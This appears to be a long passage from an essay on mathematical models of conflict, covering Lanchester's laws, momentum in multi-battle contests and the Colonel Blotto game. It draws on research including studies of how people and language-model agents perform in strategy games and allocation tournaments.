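A force can also lose effectiveness because its commanders act at different times. *Unifying warfighting functions in mathematical modelling* (Ahern, Zuparic and colleagues, 2023) combines the square law with the Kuramoto-Sakaguchi model, which physicists use for oscillators that influence each other's timing. Each decision-maker repeatedly observes, orients, decides and acts, and an angle on a circle represents their place in this cycle. Connections between decision-makers tend to synchronise their cycles, and each side also tries to stay ahead of its opponent.

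A side's effectiveness in the square law is then

physical effectiveness × O × (1 + sin Δ)/2,

where Δ is its average lead over the enemy in the cycle and O measures how closely its own decision-makers agree. O is 1 when they are all at the same point and 0 when they are spread evenly around the circle. If half of them are a quarter of a cycle behind the rest, O is 0.71. Under the square law, that is as bad as losing 16% of the force.

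Being ahead of the enemy in the cycle matters more. If both sides are perfectly synchronised, A's 100 units can match B's 300 by keeping a lead of about 51 degrees, or a seventh of a cycle. If A leads by a quarter of a cycle, B can't inflict any losses.

That last result depends heavily on the formula. Ahern and colleagues chose a sine curve because positions on a circle repeat, and did not fit it to battles. Under this formula, a lead of a seventh of a cycle has the same effect whether the cycle takes a minute or a week. The related paper *Mathematical modelling of decision cycles in a competitive environment with neutral parties* (2022) shows that changing how synchronisation affects the competition can change which parameters matter most.

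Ahern and colleagues motivate the model with historical victories, such as the English defeat of a larger French army at Crécy in 1346. Crécy is weak evidence for the value of coordination because the English also had the longbow. A stronger test would measure decision times and casualties in many exercises, including those the better-coordinated side lost.

*Optimising structure in a networked Lanchester Model for Fires and Manoeuvre* (Kalloniatis, Hoek and colleagues, 2021) models where units are rather than when they decide. One network determines which units can reinforce each other, and another which units fight each other. In a small example, two Blue units of strength 0.5 each face two Red units of strength 0.4 each, and Red has two more units of 0.4 in reserve. Red loses if its killing rate is 0.91 times Blue's and wins if it is 0.92 times Blue's. Under the square law, Red would need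 only 0.39 times Blue's rate if all of its 1.6 units of strength could fight Blue's 1.0 from the start, so slow reinforcement removes most of the advantage of Red's greater numbers.

Kalloniatis and colleagues then gave each side 50 equal units but made Red half as lethal as Blue. With random networks, Blue won. They then changed Red's connections one at a time, about 100,000 times, and kept each change that improved Red's results. With these networks, Red won, and increasing its lethality beyond half of Blue's helped it little further.

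When the goal was mainly to destroy Blue, the search produced a Red force with some "sacrificial" units, which fought many enemies at once without support. When preserving Red's force mattered more, Red concentrated on a few Blue units and reinforced its attackers from a well-connected reserve. Red's losses were very small, but about 90% of Blue survived.

Under the square law, a force that matches an equally large opponent with only half the opponent's lethality could also match 41% more opponents of its own quality. This gain is substantial but much smaller than A would need against B. It is also probably an overestimate, because only Red could reorganise. Blue's units kept the same connections and could not choose new targets, so Red could occupy many of them with one weak unit.

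Kalloniatis and colleagues planned to judge the model by whether it reproduced recognisable military ideas, and they found feints, concentration and suppressive fire. This is a reason to take the model seriously as a description of tactics, but it is not evidence that organisation would double a real army's effectiveness.

### Swarms of drones

Drone swarms face several of these problems at once, because the drones have to find targets, avoid duplicating attacks and get through defences. Das mentions recent work by Ji and others that combines Lanchester's laws with Nash equilibrium to model fights between autonomous swarms. In such a model, a swarm's effectiveness depends partly on the choice of strategy.

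The salvo model gives a simple account of attack drones that can be used only once. If a defence can stop 90 drones and 100 attack, ten get through. Adding 10% more drones doubles that to 20. Making each of the original 100 drones 10% more likely to destroy what it reaches adds only one hit. If the defence instead needs 10% more effort to stop each drone, it stops about 82, and 18 get through. Near the limit of the defence, being harder to intercept therefore helps almost as much as greater numbers, and accuracy helps much less.

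This advantage depends on coordination. If the same 100 drones arrive in two waves of 50 and the defenders have time to reload, none get through. In an attack where some do get through, they waste hits if they choose targets separately, as the uncoordinated soldiers did. This arithmetic assumes that defences stop every drone up to their limit, but real defences may miss some even when far below it.

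### Higher effectiveness or a different law?

If information simply multiplies a side's effectiveness, the break-even ratio should stay the same when both forces grow. It does when a side can't tell live targets from dead ones and each new enemy unit takes its own position, because the side's effectiveness is halved for a force of 100 and for one of 10,000. The ratio also stays the same for synchronised decisions, but only because Ahern and colleagues assumed that synchronisation acts as a multiplier.

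Hiding in a fixed area changes the law of combat as well as the hidden side's effectiveness. If side A hides 100 units among 1,000 positions, they can hold off 469 opponents, but 400 units in the same positions can hold off only 938, so the break-even ratio of opponents to hidden units falls from 4.7 to 2.3. Finding an enemy fleet first, by contrast, lets a side remove ships before the exchange begins, and the ordinary rules apply to the ships that remain.

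An experiment could distinguish a multiplier from a change of law by finding the break-even ratio at two force sizes, on the same ground and with the same sensors. Training exercises like those Johnson analysed could supply the data if the organisers varied force sizes and what each side could see.

In the example with 1,000 positions, hiding helps A as much as making its weapons 20 times as effective, far more than its initial 10% edge in shooting. But A can lose this advantage during the battle. If B learns enough to aim a tenth of its fire, the factor falls from 20 to about 6, while A's 10% edge in shooting remains.

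## Successive battles: whether an early lead decides the outcome

Most wars, election campaigns and commercial rivalries consist of many battles, and the first can affect the rest in three ways. The winner's survivors may go on to the next fight, as in Lanchester's model when a force fights the parts of a divided enemy one after another. The winner may also gain money, land or equipment that makes it stronger in later battles. The loser may try less hard because the overall prize is now harder to win, even if both sides start every battle with the same resources.

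A first win also helps because it counts toward the total needed to win the series. If two equal sides play a best-of-three series and try equally hard throughout, the winner of the first battle takes the series 75% of the time. Momentum, meaning anything that makes a side more likely to win the next battle because it won the last one, raises that figure.

### Why the loser tries less hard

Suppose two equally skilled sides play best of three for a prize worth 1. Each battle follows the ratio form with m = 1, and neither side has a budget limit. We can solve this backwards. If the sides split the first two battles, the third decides the prize. Each side then spends 1/4 for an even chance of winning, so a tie after two battles is worth 1/2 − 1/4 = 1/4 to each side.

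In the second battle, the first winner gets 1 by winning and 1/4 by losing, so the battle is worth 3/4 to it. The other side gets 1/4 by winning and nothing by losing, so the battle is worth only 1/4. When a battle is worth V1 to one side and V2 to the other, side 1 spends

V1²V2 / (V1 + V2)²,

and side 2 spends the same with the labels swapped. The first winner therefore spends 9/64 and its opponent 3/64. The first winner wins the second battle 75% of the time and the series with probability 3/4 + 1/4 × 1/2, or 87.5%.

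Harris and Vickers (1987), in *Racing with Uncertainty*, had already found this pattern in a model of races, where the leader tries harder than the follower and both try harder as the gap closes. Klumpp and Polborn (2005), in *Primaries and the New Hampshire Effect*, solved the best-of-three case to explain why American presidential candidates spend so heavily in the small states that vote first. The first win matters even more in their longer series. With 99 battles, the winner of the first battle takes the prize 90.5% of the time, compared with 54% if both sides always tried equally hard.

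Losing the first battle discourages a side more when battles are more decisive, meaning when m is higher. For any m below 2, the second battle is worth (2 + m) / (2 − m) times as much to the first winner as to the loser. At m = 0.5 this ratio is about 1.7, and the first winner takes the series 78% of the time. At m = 2, two equal sides in a deciding battle would together spend as much as the prize is worth, so the loser of the first battle gains nothing by reaching a tie and has no reason to continue.

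The same mechanism magnifies small differences in skill. If one side is 10% more effective and m is 1, it wins 52.4% of single battles. It would win 53.6% of best-of-three series if both sides always spent equally, but wins 56.1% when both adjust their spending. Klumpp and Polborn calculated results for longer series with a 20% edge. Over 19 battles, the better side wins 97% of the time, compared with about 66% with equal spending.

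The better side starts such a series as if it were already ahead. It spends 0.052 on the first battle while its opponent spends 0.006, and it wins more than 91% of the time. If it loses, both sides spend far more on the second battle, and the weaker side has about a 36% chance of winning that too. After two upsets, the weaker side spends three times as much as the stronger one and becomes the favourite. Klumpp and Polborn caution that these results assume both sides know who is better. If they don't, lucky early wins could convince both that the weaker side is the stronger.

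### Rules that weaken the effect

The table covers several sets of rules, all with m = 1. The last column shows what would happen if both sides always tried equally hard.

| Rules | First winner's chance in the next battle | First winner's chance of the prize | With equal effort |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best of three | 75% | 87.5% | 75% |
| Tug-of-war: first to lead by two wins | 81% | 91% | 75% |
| First to win two in a row | 67% | 75% | 67% |
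| Best of three, cost rises with the square of effort | 56% | 78% | 75% |
| Best of three, each battle also pays a quarter of the main prize | 62.5% | 81% | 75% |

The side that is behind has less reason to try in a tug-of-war than in a best-of-three contest, because a tie is worth less. A tug-of-war can continue indefinitely, so any lead can disappear, but catching up only restores an even contest that may be long and take a lot of effort. Deng, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *On Rent Dissipation in Dynamic Multi-battle Contests*, proved that lengthening a tug-of-war does not solve this problem. As the lead grows, the leader's chance of winning the next battle approaches 100%, even when the finish is still many battles away.

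An early lead can decide the outcome when only the number of past wins matters, not their order, because an early win then counts permanently. If the prize instead goes to whoever wins several battles in a row, a single loss erases the leader's progress, and both sides keep fighting hard. Random resets to the starting position have a similar effect.

Rising costs help because each extra unit of effort costs the leader more than the last. Squared costs with m = 1 give the same model as constant costs with m = 0.5. Karagözoğlu, Sağlam and Turan (2020) showed in *Tullock Brings Perseverance and Suspense to Tug-of-War* that under rising costs the side that is behind never stops fighting, although it fights less hard than the leader. They contrast this with an earlier tug-of-war model by Kai Konrad and Dan Kovenock, in which the side that exerts more effort always wins the battle, and the winner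 of the first battle takes the prize without further effort.

Prizes for single battles give the side that is behind something to fight for besides the overall result. *Multi-battle contests* (Konrad and Kovenock, 2009) found that with such prizes even a large lead does not fully discourage the other side, although the higher spender still wins every battle. In the best-of-three example, the imbalance disappears when the prize for each battle equals the main prize. An organiser could instead handicap the leader. With m = 1, making the loser of the first battle three times as effective in the second would give it an even chance. In a similar model, *Biasing Dynamic Contests Between Ex-Ante Symmetric Players* (Barbieri and Serena, 2020) found that the handicaps that maximise effort remove momentum completely.

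### When winnings make a side stronger

Suppose two equally skilled sides, with forces of size A and B, fight over a stream of new resources under the ratio form. Each side commits its whole force and adds whatever it wins to that force. On average, the first side gains (A/B)^m units for every unit the second gains, and it needs to gain A/B units to keep the same percentage lead. If A is larger than B, that lead therefore grows when m is above 1, stays the same when m is 1, and shrinks when m is below 1.

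Suppose A starts 10% ahead. When the combined size of the two forces has grown tenfold, A leads by 134% if m is 2 and by 3% if m is 0.5.

If the sides differ in skill, A gains (aA/bB)^m units for each of B's. Here is what happens on average to our 100 units with a 10% edge in effectiveness when they compete in this way against 300:

| Decisiveness (m) | Result for A |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | Catches up after B has grown 93-fold, and ends up about 10% larger |
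| 1 | Catches up after B has grown 59,000-fold |
| 2 | Never exceeds 168 units, however large B becomes |

A side with a small edge in skill can thus grow to overtake a rival that starts with three times its resources, but only where resources are not very decisive, and even then very slowly. With m = 2, a 10% edge lets a side outgrow only rivals that start with less than 1.21 times its resources.

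Chance can create a lasting lead even when m is 1. If two sides start with 100 units each and fight for one unit at a time, their shares eventually settle close to 50%, with a standard deviation of 3.5 percentage points. If they fight for 100 units at a time, every final split is equally likely. (This model is called Pólya's urn.) With stakes that large, the first few results strongly affect the final split, even though only luck decides who wins them.

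Many contests also give both sides an income that they don't have to fight for. Suppose battle winners receive a fraction f of all new resources and the two sides share the rest equally. The equal income dilutes any lead, so a small lead widens only if

f × m > 1.

### Does winning cause more winning?

Better players are more likely to win both the first battle and the second, so a correlation between the two results is not proof of momentum. Malueg and Yates (2010), in *Testing Contest Theory*, therefore studied best-of-three tennis matches in which the players had equal betting odds. As the theory predicts, these matches ended in two sets more often than in three, and when they went to a third set, the two players were equally likely to win it.

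This test can't rule out differences that the bookmakers missed. If one player is in better form that day and has a 65% chance of winning each set, 54.5% of such matches would end in two sets even without momentum. Third sets would also look even in the records, with the winner of the second set winning half of them, because the player in better form is as likely to have won the first set as the second.

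*Does Success Breed Success?* (Gauriot and Page, 2019) came closer to an experiment by looking at balls that bounced very near a line, where a tiny difference in placement changes who is likely to win the point but reveals little about who is better. The working paper of the same name describes point-by-point tracking data from 2005 to 2009. According to Oxera's *Like an economist at Wimbledon*, the study used bounces between 1 and 6 cm from a line.

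Among men, winning such a point substantially raised the chance of winning the next one, according to the working paper. Among women, it had no significant effect. The design shows that winning one point can make a player more likely to win the next, but not whether the reason is a change in incentives or in confidence.

Descamps, Ke and Page (2022), in *How success breeds success*, created random early successes in a laboratory competition and confirmed that they raised the chance of later success. In another laboratory study, *New Hampshire Effect*, Mago and Sheremeta found the predicted advantage for the first winner, but participants overspent in every battle. As a result, participants spent more on a series of battles than on simultaneous battles, whereas the theory predicts they would spend less. Karagözoğlu and colleagues describe a tug-of-war experiment that also contradicts the most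 extreme form of discouragement, since people spent less than predicted on the first battle and more on later ones.

Elections give mixed evidence. Klumpp and Polborn reasoned that a candidate who was simply better would win early and late primaries at the same rate, whereas momentum should make later wins more common. In seven of the ten nomination races they tabulated from 1976 to 2004, the nominee did better after March, but rivals may have dropped out by then, for lack of money or for other reasons. Researchers used over 325,000 interviews from the 2016 primaries to test whether voters moved towards candidates because those candidates had won earlier states, and concluded that staggering the primaries did not affect the outcome (Vanderbilt University, *The momentum myth*, 2019). This is evidence against momentum among voters, but weaker evidence about candidates' spending, which is the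 source of momentum in Klumpp and Polborn's model.

Sports leads can look like momentum when they are only accumulated luck. *Safe Leads and Lead Changes in Competitive Team Sports* (2015) models the score difference in basketball as a random walk, in which past scoring has no effect on future scoring. For equal teams, the chance that a lead of L points lasts for the remaining time τ is

erf(L / √(4Dτ)),

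where D measures how quickly the score difference wanders and erf, the error function, rises from 0 to 1. With four times as long to play, a lead has to be twice as large to be equally safe. In games from the National Basketball Association, this model overestimated the safety of leads by at most 6.2%. A lead in basketball gives a team points but no extra players, so there is nothing to reinvest.

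### Gold leads in team video games

In the video games League of Legends and Dota 2, teams of five earn gold and spend it on equipment that makes them stronger. *How Gold to Make the Golden Snitch* (Huang, Lu and colleagues, 2024) uses 7,046 professional games of League of Legends and 7,230 of Dota 2 to estimate how a lead in total wealth affects a team's chance of winning the next team fight.

| Lead in wealth | League of Legends | Dota 2 |
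|---|---|---|
| 10% | 72% | 64% |
| 20% | 87% | 76% |

For small leads, their curves match the ratio form with an m of about 9.4 in League of Legends and 5.9 in Dota 2. Teams also earn gold without fighting each other, but by the condition above, a small lead would still widen if fight winners received more than about 11% of new gold in League of Legends, or 17% in Dota 2.

These figures probably overstate the effect of gold. Huang and colleagues had no reliable measure of team skill, so they fitted the curves as if all teams were equally skilled. Better teams are usually richer, but they also fight better with the same equipment. If a team with 10% more gold is typically also 10% more effective for other reasons, the true values of m are half as large. A small lead would then still tend to widen, but only if battle winners received about twice as large a share of new gold. To separate the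 effects of gold and skill, researchers would need chance events that give one team extra gold, similar to the tennis bounces.

The number of survivors also matters within a single fight. *Allocation Before the Clock* (2026) reports that in professional League of Legends, the side with more players nearby was rarely the next to lose a player. Lanchester's square law would predict this, although better teams may also be better at bringing more players to a fight.

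StarCraft fights seem about as sensitive to resources. The more valuable army won 61.7% of Synnaeve and Bessière's closely matched fights, which corresponds to a decisiveness of about 10 if that army was worth 5% more on average. But a player who loses one fight can still be ahead in workers or production, so we can't infer from this how often the winner of the first fight wins the game.

Game designers sometimes add a large late prize to make comebacks possible. League of Legends and Dota 2 both have a monster that gives a big reward to the team that kills it. Huang and colleagues calculated which reward would produce the most surprising games. For equally skilled teams, it was about 2,800 gold in League of Legends and 5,200 in Dota 2, or two to three minutes' income, and it rose as the gap in skill widened. The prize helps the trailing team only if that team can win a fight, and until then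 the leader is more likely to collect the prize.

### AI agents in long games

An early lead is hard to study if the score doesn't measure it accurately. *Rome Wasn't Built in One Turn* (Liu, Che and colleagues, 2026) examines this problem in Freeciv, an open-source game in which players build rival civilisations over many turns. The researchers saved positions from different games and had the game's built-in players finish each one eight times. They then compared pairs of positions from similar stages to check whether the one with the higher score led to the better final score.

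In the first tenth of the game, the position with the higher score led to the worse result in 55% of pairs, so the score predicted the result slightly less reliably than a coin toss. In the last tenth, the figure was 8%. Across eight strategy games, including chess and backgammon, the overall rate ranged from 8% to 68%. The same built-in players finished every Freeciv game, so the results don't reflect better players taking over some positions.

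Early advantages can still last, even when the score does not show them. A player who invests in growth may have a low score but a strong position. Liu and colleagues trained a language model to predict final results, and it chose the better position in 77.5% of new pairs in which the score was misleading. Five leading models without this training did so in only 26% to 34%. The positions therefore contained evidence of lasting advantages, but the score did not reflect it, and models that judged a position by how good it looked at the time missed it too.

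*CodeClash* (Yang, Lieret and colleagues, 2025) provides the largest set of repeated contests between AI agents. In 1,680 tournaments of 15 rounds each, two language models edited their own programs between rounds, and the programs then competed at games such as poker or tank combat. OpenAI's o3 won 65% of its rounds overall, but only 26% after a single loss and less than 10% after five losses in a row. Yang and colleagues conclude that the models could not rethink a failing strategy.

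Differences between opponents could explain these figures equally well. A model that has just lost is more likely to be facing a strong opponent, or playing a game it is bad at. Suppose o3's chance of winning stayed fixed within each tournament but varied between tournaments, following a beta distribution (a standard way to describe how a probability varies) that matches the first two figures. Its chance after five losses would then be about 8%, even without momentum or a failure to adapt. A better test would restart the same tournament many times from a point where chance had decided a close round, as Liu and colleagues did with saved positions.

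AI agents have so far played too few full games of Civilization VI to show how much an early lead helps them. In *CivBench* (Andrews, Wilkinson and colleagues, 2026), language-model agents won 3 of 23 games against the built-in opponents.

### What pulls a leader back

Imitation can stop a lead from widening, because a follower can often copy an advance for less than it cost the leader to make it. In one of Freeciv's rule sets, a technology becomes cheaper for a player who has an embassy with a nation that already knows it. We can add this to the reinvestment model by letting imitation close a fraction c of the gap each year. If total resources grow at a rate g, a small lead widens only when

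g × (f × m − 1) > c.

If m is 2, resources grow by 30% a year and battle winners receive all the new resources, imitation has to close about 30% of the gap each year to hold the lead steady. The dispute over AI leads that RAND's study examines is therefore about whether gains compound faster than rivals can copy them. But if f × m is below 1, faster growth makes the lead fade sooner.

Alliances against the leader can have a much larger effect. Suppose three sides have 40, 30 and 30 units. With m = 2, the largest has a 64% chance of beating either of the others alone but only a 31% chance of beating both together. High decisiveness therefore helps a leader against a single rival but makes an alliance against it more dangerous. A lead may also be less secure against more opponents even if they don't cooperate. In Yang and colleagues' tournaments, the winner changed from one round to the next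 18% of the time with two players and 48% with six, though the winner would change more often with six even by chance alone.

Rivals can combine against a leader only if they notice the lead in time. Andrews and colleagues advised their agents to check every 20 turns how close each player was to winning, but the agents did so only every 30 to 75 turns. In 8 of 20 defeats they could have foreseen, the agents did not check at all in the last 20 turns.

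A leader can also win more than it can use, because conquered land needs garrisons and a larger organisation may be harder to coordinate. If a side with A units can use only A^h of them in battle, where h is less than 1, the effective decisiveness falls from m to m × h. With m = 1.5 and h = 0.6, it falls to 0.9, so a lead that would have grown shrinks slowly instead.

Overspending on the first battles can do similar damage. Klumpp and Polborn recount that Howard Dean spent so much in Iowa and New Hampshire during the 2004 Democratic presidential primaries that his campaign could not pay its staff afterwards. In their model, candidates should spend heavily early, but they have no budget limit, so one who loses the first state can still pay to compete in the second.

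## Dividing forces among several fronts at once

In the Colonel Blotto game, which the mathematician Émile Borel introduced in 1921, two sides divide fixed forces among n separate fronts without seeing each other's plans. They commit all their forces at once, whereas in a series of battles each side learns one result before it commits to the next. The larger force on each front wins it, and in the basic version each side tries to win as many fronts as it can.

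When two equal sides divide their forces among several fronts, no fixed split is safe. Suppose each side has 12 units for three fronts. A 5-5-2 split beats 4-4-4, 6-3-3 beats 5-5-2, and 4-4-4 beats 6-3-3, each by winning two fronts. An opponent who knows the other side's split can always give up the front where that side is strongest and use the units saved to outnumber it on the others. Each side therefore has to choose its split at random.

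### How many fronts a smaller force can expect

*The Colonel Blotto game* (Roberson, 2006) solves the game for unequal forces. If r is above 2/n, a side with a fraction r of its opponent's forces wins on average a fraction r/2 of the n fronts, so a side with half its opponent's forces wins on average a quarter of them.

For example, side A might have 100 units and side B 300, to divide among ten fronts. B averages 30 units per front, and its best plan makes its force on any front equally likely to be anything from 0 to 60. Each unit A sends to a front, up to 60, therefore adds 1/60 to its chance of winning there. A's 100 units win about 1.7 fronts on average, a sixth of the total. A's best plan is to send nothing to each front two thirds of the time and otherwise use the same distribution as B. On average, it then fights on a third of the fronts and wins half of those.

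The forces on all the fronts also have to add up to the right total. B can do this by pairing its ten fronts and giving each pair 60 units. One front in each pair gets a random number between 0 and 60, and the other gets the rest. The game is harder to solve when forces come in whole units. According to *An Equilibrium Analysis of the Arad-Rubinstein Game* (2024), Hart found solutions in 2008 for every case with equal forces, but only for special cases with unequal forces.

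If each of A's units counts as 1.1 of B's, A's expected share of the fronts rises from 16.7% to 18.3%. If the fighting on each front follows the square law, the share rises only to 17.5%.

Lanchester's advice to keep a force together suits a side that wants to destroy the enemy, because its survivors can fight again. In the Blotto game, surplus units on a front achieve nothing, since winning by 50 units is no better than winning by one. If B sent all 300 units to one front, it could take only that front, so it has to spread out. A, the weaker side, gains by concentrating on a few fronts that B can't predict. Kovenock and Roberson (2010), in *Conflicts with Multiple Battlefields*, call this a "guerrilla warfare" strategy.

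### Other ways of deciding the fronts and the war

Neither side needs to randomise if the ratio form with m = 1 decides each front. Kovenock and Roberson describe a 1958 result by Friedman, in which each side divides its forces in proportion to the fronts' values and expects a share of the total value equal to its share of all the forces. A therefore expects 25% of the total value instead of 16.7%. Knowing B's plan would not help A, because A's best reply is the split it would have chosen anyway.

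When the side with the larger force at a front always wins it, the game is more complicated if fronts differ in value. Roberson's result still holds as long as there are at least three fronts of each value.

A side that needs a majority of the fronts faces a different problem, but the solution is the same when there are three equal fronts and the sides have equal forces. Neither side can win all three if both commit everything, so the winner always takes two fronts and the loser one. Weinstein (2012), in *Two Notes on the Blotto Game*, notes that a plan solves this game if the force it sends to each front is equally likely to be any amount from zero to two thirds of the side's total. In 2010, Kovenock and Roberson described the majority game as largely an open question in other cases. *Optimal Strategies of Blotto Games* (2019) studies how to find plans that guarantee a given probability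 of a chosen result, such as winning a majority.

Under the ratio form, adding fronts to a majority contest hurts the smaller side, just as lengthening a series does. If both sides split evenly, A has a 16% chance of taking two fronts out of three and a 5% chance of taking five out of nine. (An even split is also the solution when the battles come one after another, as Klumpp and Konrad (2018), in *Sequential Majoritarian Blotto Games*, found.)

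The smaller side does best when one success is enough. In a weakest-link contest, the defender must hold every front and the attacker needs to win only one, as when a single break-in compromises a computer network. Kovenock and Roberson solve a version in which each unit costs 1 and whoever commits the larger force to a front wins it. Suppose there are ten targets, a success is worth 1 to the attacker, and holding all ten is worth 20 to the defender. The attacker then attacks half the time, choosing one target at random, and succeeds in half of those attacks. The defender has to guard all ten targets equally, so it spends twenty times as much as the attacker and still loses a quarter of the time.

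### Opening more fronts

A side that can't add units may be able to add fronts. The table shows how this changes A's prospects against B when the larger force takes each front and B takes any ties. For four to six fronts, the expected shares come from a formula in Roberson's *Errata* (2010). The last column assumes that A sends all 100 units to one front chosen at random. B can hold at most three fronts against that force.

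| Number of fronts | Share of fronts A expects to take | A's chance of taking at least one front |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0% | 0% |
| 4 | 12.5% | 25% |
| 5 | 16% | 40% |
| 6 | 16.7% | 50% |
| 10 | 16.7% | 70% |
| 30 | 16.7% | 90% |

Beyond six fronts, opening more does not increase the share A can expect. In a weakest-link contest, each new front still improves its chances.

With only three fronts, B has exactly enough units to match A's whole force on each. If A's units are 10% more effective, B can match that force on only two fronts, and A can take a front at least one time in three. A small edge in skill can therefore matter a lot when the larger side has just enough units to cover every front, although 30 more units would let B cover all three again.

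### What it is worth to know the opponent's split

Skill can also help a side predict where its opponent will be weak. *Not Yet* (Dagaev, Ivanov and colleagues, 2026) reports tournaments in which each player divided 100 campaign trips among nine states and won a match by taking more states than the opponent. The split that won the first tournament was 4, 13, 3, 17, 21, 3, 21, 5 and 13. A rival who knew this split could take its five weakest states with only 33 trips. Against a nearly even split, with 11 trips in eight states and 12 in the other, the same rival would need 60 trips to take five states.

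An even split is the hardest one for a well-informed opponent to beat. To win a majority of an odd number of fronts, the informed side has to outnumber its opponent on the weakest (n + 1)/2 of them. If the opponent splits evenly, these hold a fraction

(n + 1) / 2n

of its forces. That is two thirds with three fronts, five ninths with nine, and just over half with a great many. Even perfect knowledge therefore can't give a side a majority if its opponent splits evenly and has at least 1.8 times its forces on nine fronts, or twice its forces on any number. A 10% edge in effectiveness raises the limit of 1.8 to 1.98. Against B's 300 units, A can expect to take some fronts, but B can always deny it a majority.

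When the number of fronts matters, a random plan protects B only while it stays secret. In the ten-front example:

| B's plan | What A knows | Fronts A takes on average |
|---|---|---|
| Random, in pairs | Only the probabilities | 1.7 |
| Even split | The split | 3 |
| Random, in pairs | The actual split | About 5 |

Without knowing B's split, A would need about 300 units to take five fronts, so seeing B's random split helps A about as much as tripling its own force. If B suspects a leak, it does better to split evenly and lose three fronts. Acting second gives A the same advantage as a leak, provided B can't move its units in time to respond.

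Knowing which fronts are valuable helps less when the sides are very unequal. *Characterizing the interplay between information and strength in Blotto games* (2019) studies a weaker side that knows the fronts' values and a stronger side that can only estimate them. With ten fronts, a stronger side with more than five times its opponent's forces can secure at least an even result by putting more than the opponent's whole force on each of the five fronts with the highest expected values. With two fronts, the better-informed side never comes out ahead if it is even slightly weaker.

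### Experiments with people

People do about as well as the theory predicts even when they don't follow its exact strategies. Casella, Laslier and Macé (2017), in *Democracy for Polarized Committees*, tested a voting version of the game in the laboratory. Each voter could distribute a fixed number of votes over several issues, and the side with more votes on an issue won it. A minority half the size of the majority won 25% of the issues, and a minority two thirds the size of the majority won 33%.

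These figures equal r/2, although the experiment did not test Roberson's solution directly, because his game has one commander per side and the voters divided their votes individually. The theory for individual voters predicted similar results. Minority voters quickly understood that they should concentrate their votes unpredictably. Whether they concentrated on one issue or two made little difference. Majority voters alternated between covering every issue and copying the minority's tactics.

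Players in Dagaev and colleagues' tournaments did better by guessing other people's habits well than by playing the equilibrium strategy. About half the human entries put more than 11 trips in each of exactly five states, and these entries did best. In the third tournament, where a win was worth one point, they scored about 44 points more than entries that put more than 11 trips in only one state, after adjusting for the players' backgrounds.

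Entries with seven or eight states above 11 won about 5.6 states per match in that tournament, compared with 4.9 for those with five, but scored no better than the baseline. Under majority rule, beating a nearly even split by eight states to one earns no more than beating it by five to four, and spreading trips widely enough to win eight leaves too few in each state against opponents who concentrate on five.

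### Language models and trained agents

Human entries took all ten top places in each of the three tournaments, including the two that language models entered. In the third, 207 human entries faced 207 from models available in 2025. Human entries won an average of 4.63 states per match, and model entries won 4.37. The best human entry scored 86% of the possible points. Among model entries, 27% assigned more than 11 trips to only one state, compared with 7% of human entries. The nearly even split is one such allocation.

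The models' scores varied widely. Entries from Gemini 2.5 Pro, Grok 4 and GPT-5 scored between 67% and 71% of the possible points, while those from a small Llama model scored 16%. The strongest models therefore did better than the average entry, and the result does not show that people in general beat them. The human winners don't seem to have won by predicting particular opponents, since people changed their splits little when models joined.

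Training on the game can make up for a much smaller model. *MINDGAMES* (2026) reports on a contest at the NeurIPS 2025 conference in which agents played repeated rounds of Blotto on three fronts, along with other games. A small network with 6.8 million parameters, trained with the help of language models, won 78.4% of its Blotto games. A trained model with 8 billion parameters ranked above an untrained entry using GPT-5 across Blotto and two other games. But some trained agents had learned to beat particular splits of forces, so their results may not carry over to new opponents.

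Language models also have trouble being unpredictable, which matters more when opponents can study their past choices. In *Do Language Models Mix?*, Foster (2026) tested six models, including Claude Haiku 5.5 and GPT-6 Luna, on a simpler game in which two players each pick one of two options, and one tries to match while the other tries to differ. Foster also told the models to choose between two letters with stated probabilities. None did so reliably without a random number generator, and most of them almost always chose the more likely letter, but all six followed the probabilities closely when they had a generator.

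In the matching game, however, several models often did not use the generator. Against four of the six models, an opponent who had learned their habits could still earn 4% to 14% more than in equilibrium. A model that can run code could use the pairing method to draw its Blotto splits at random, but it would have to decide to do so.
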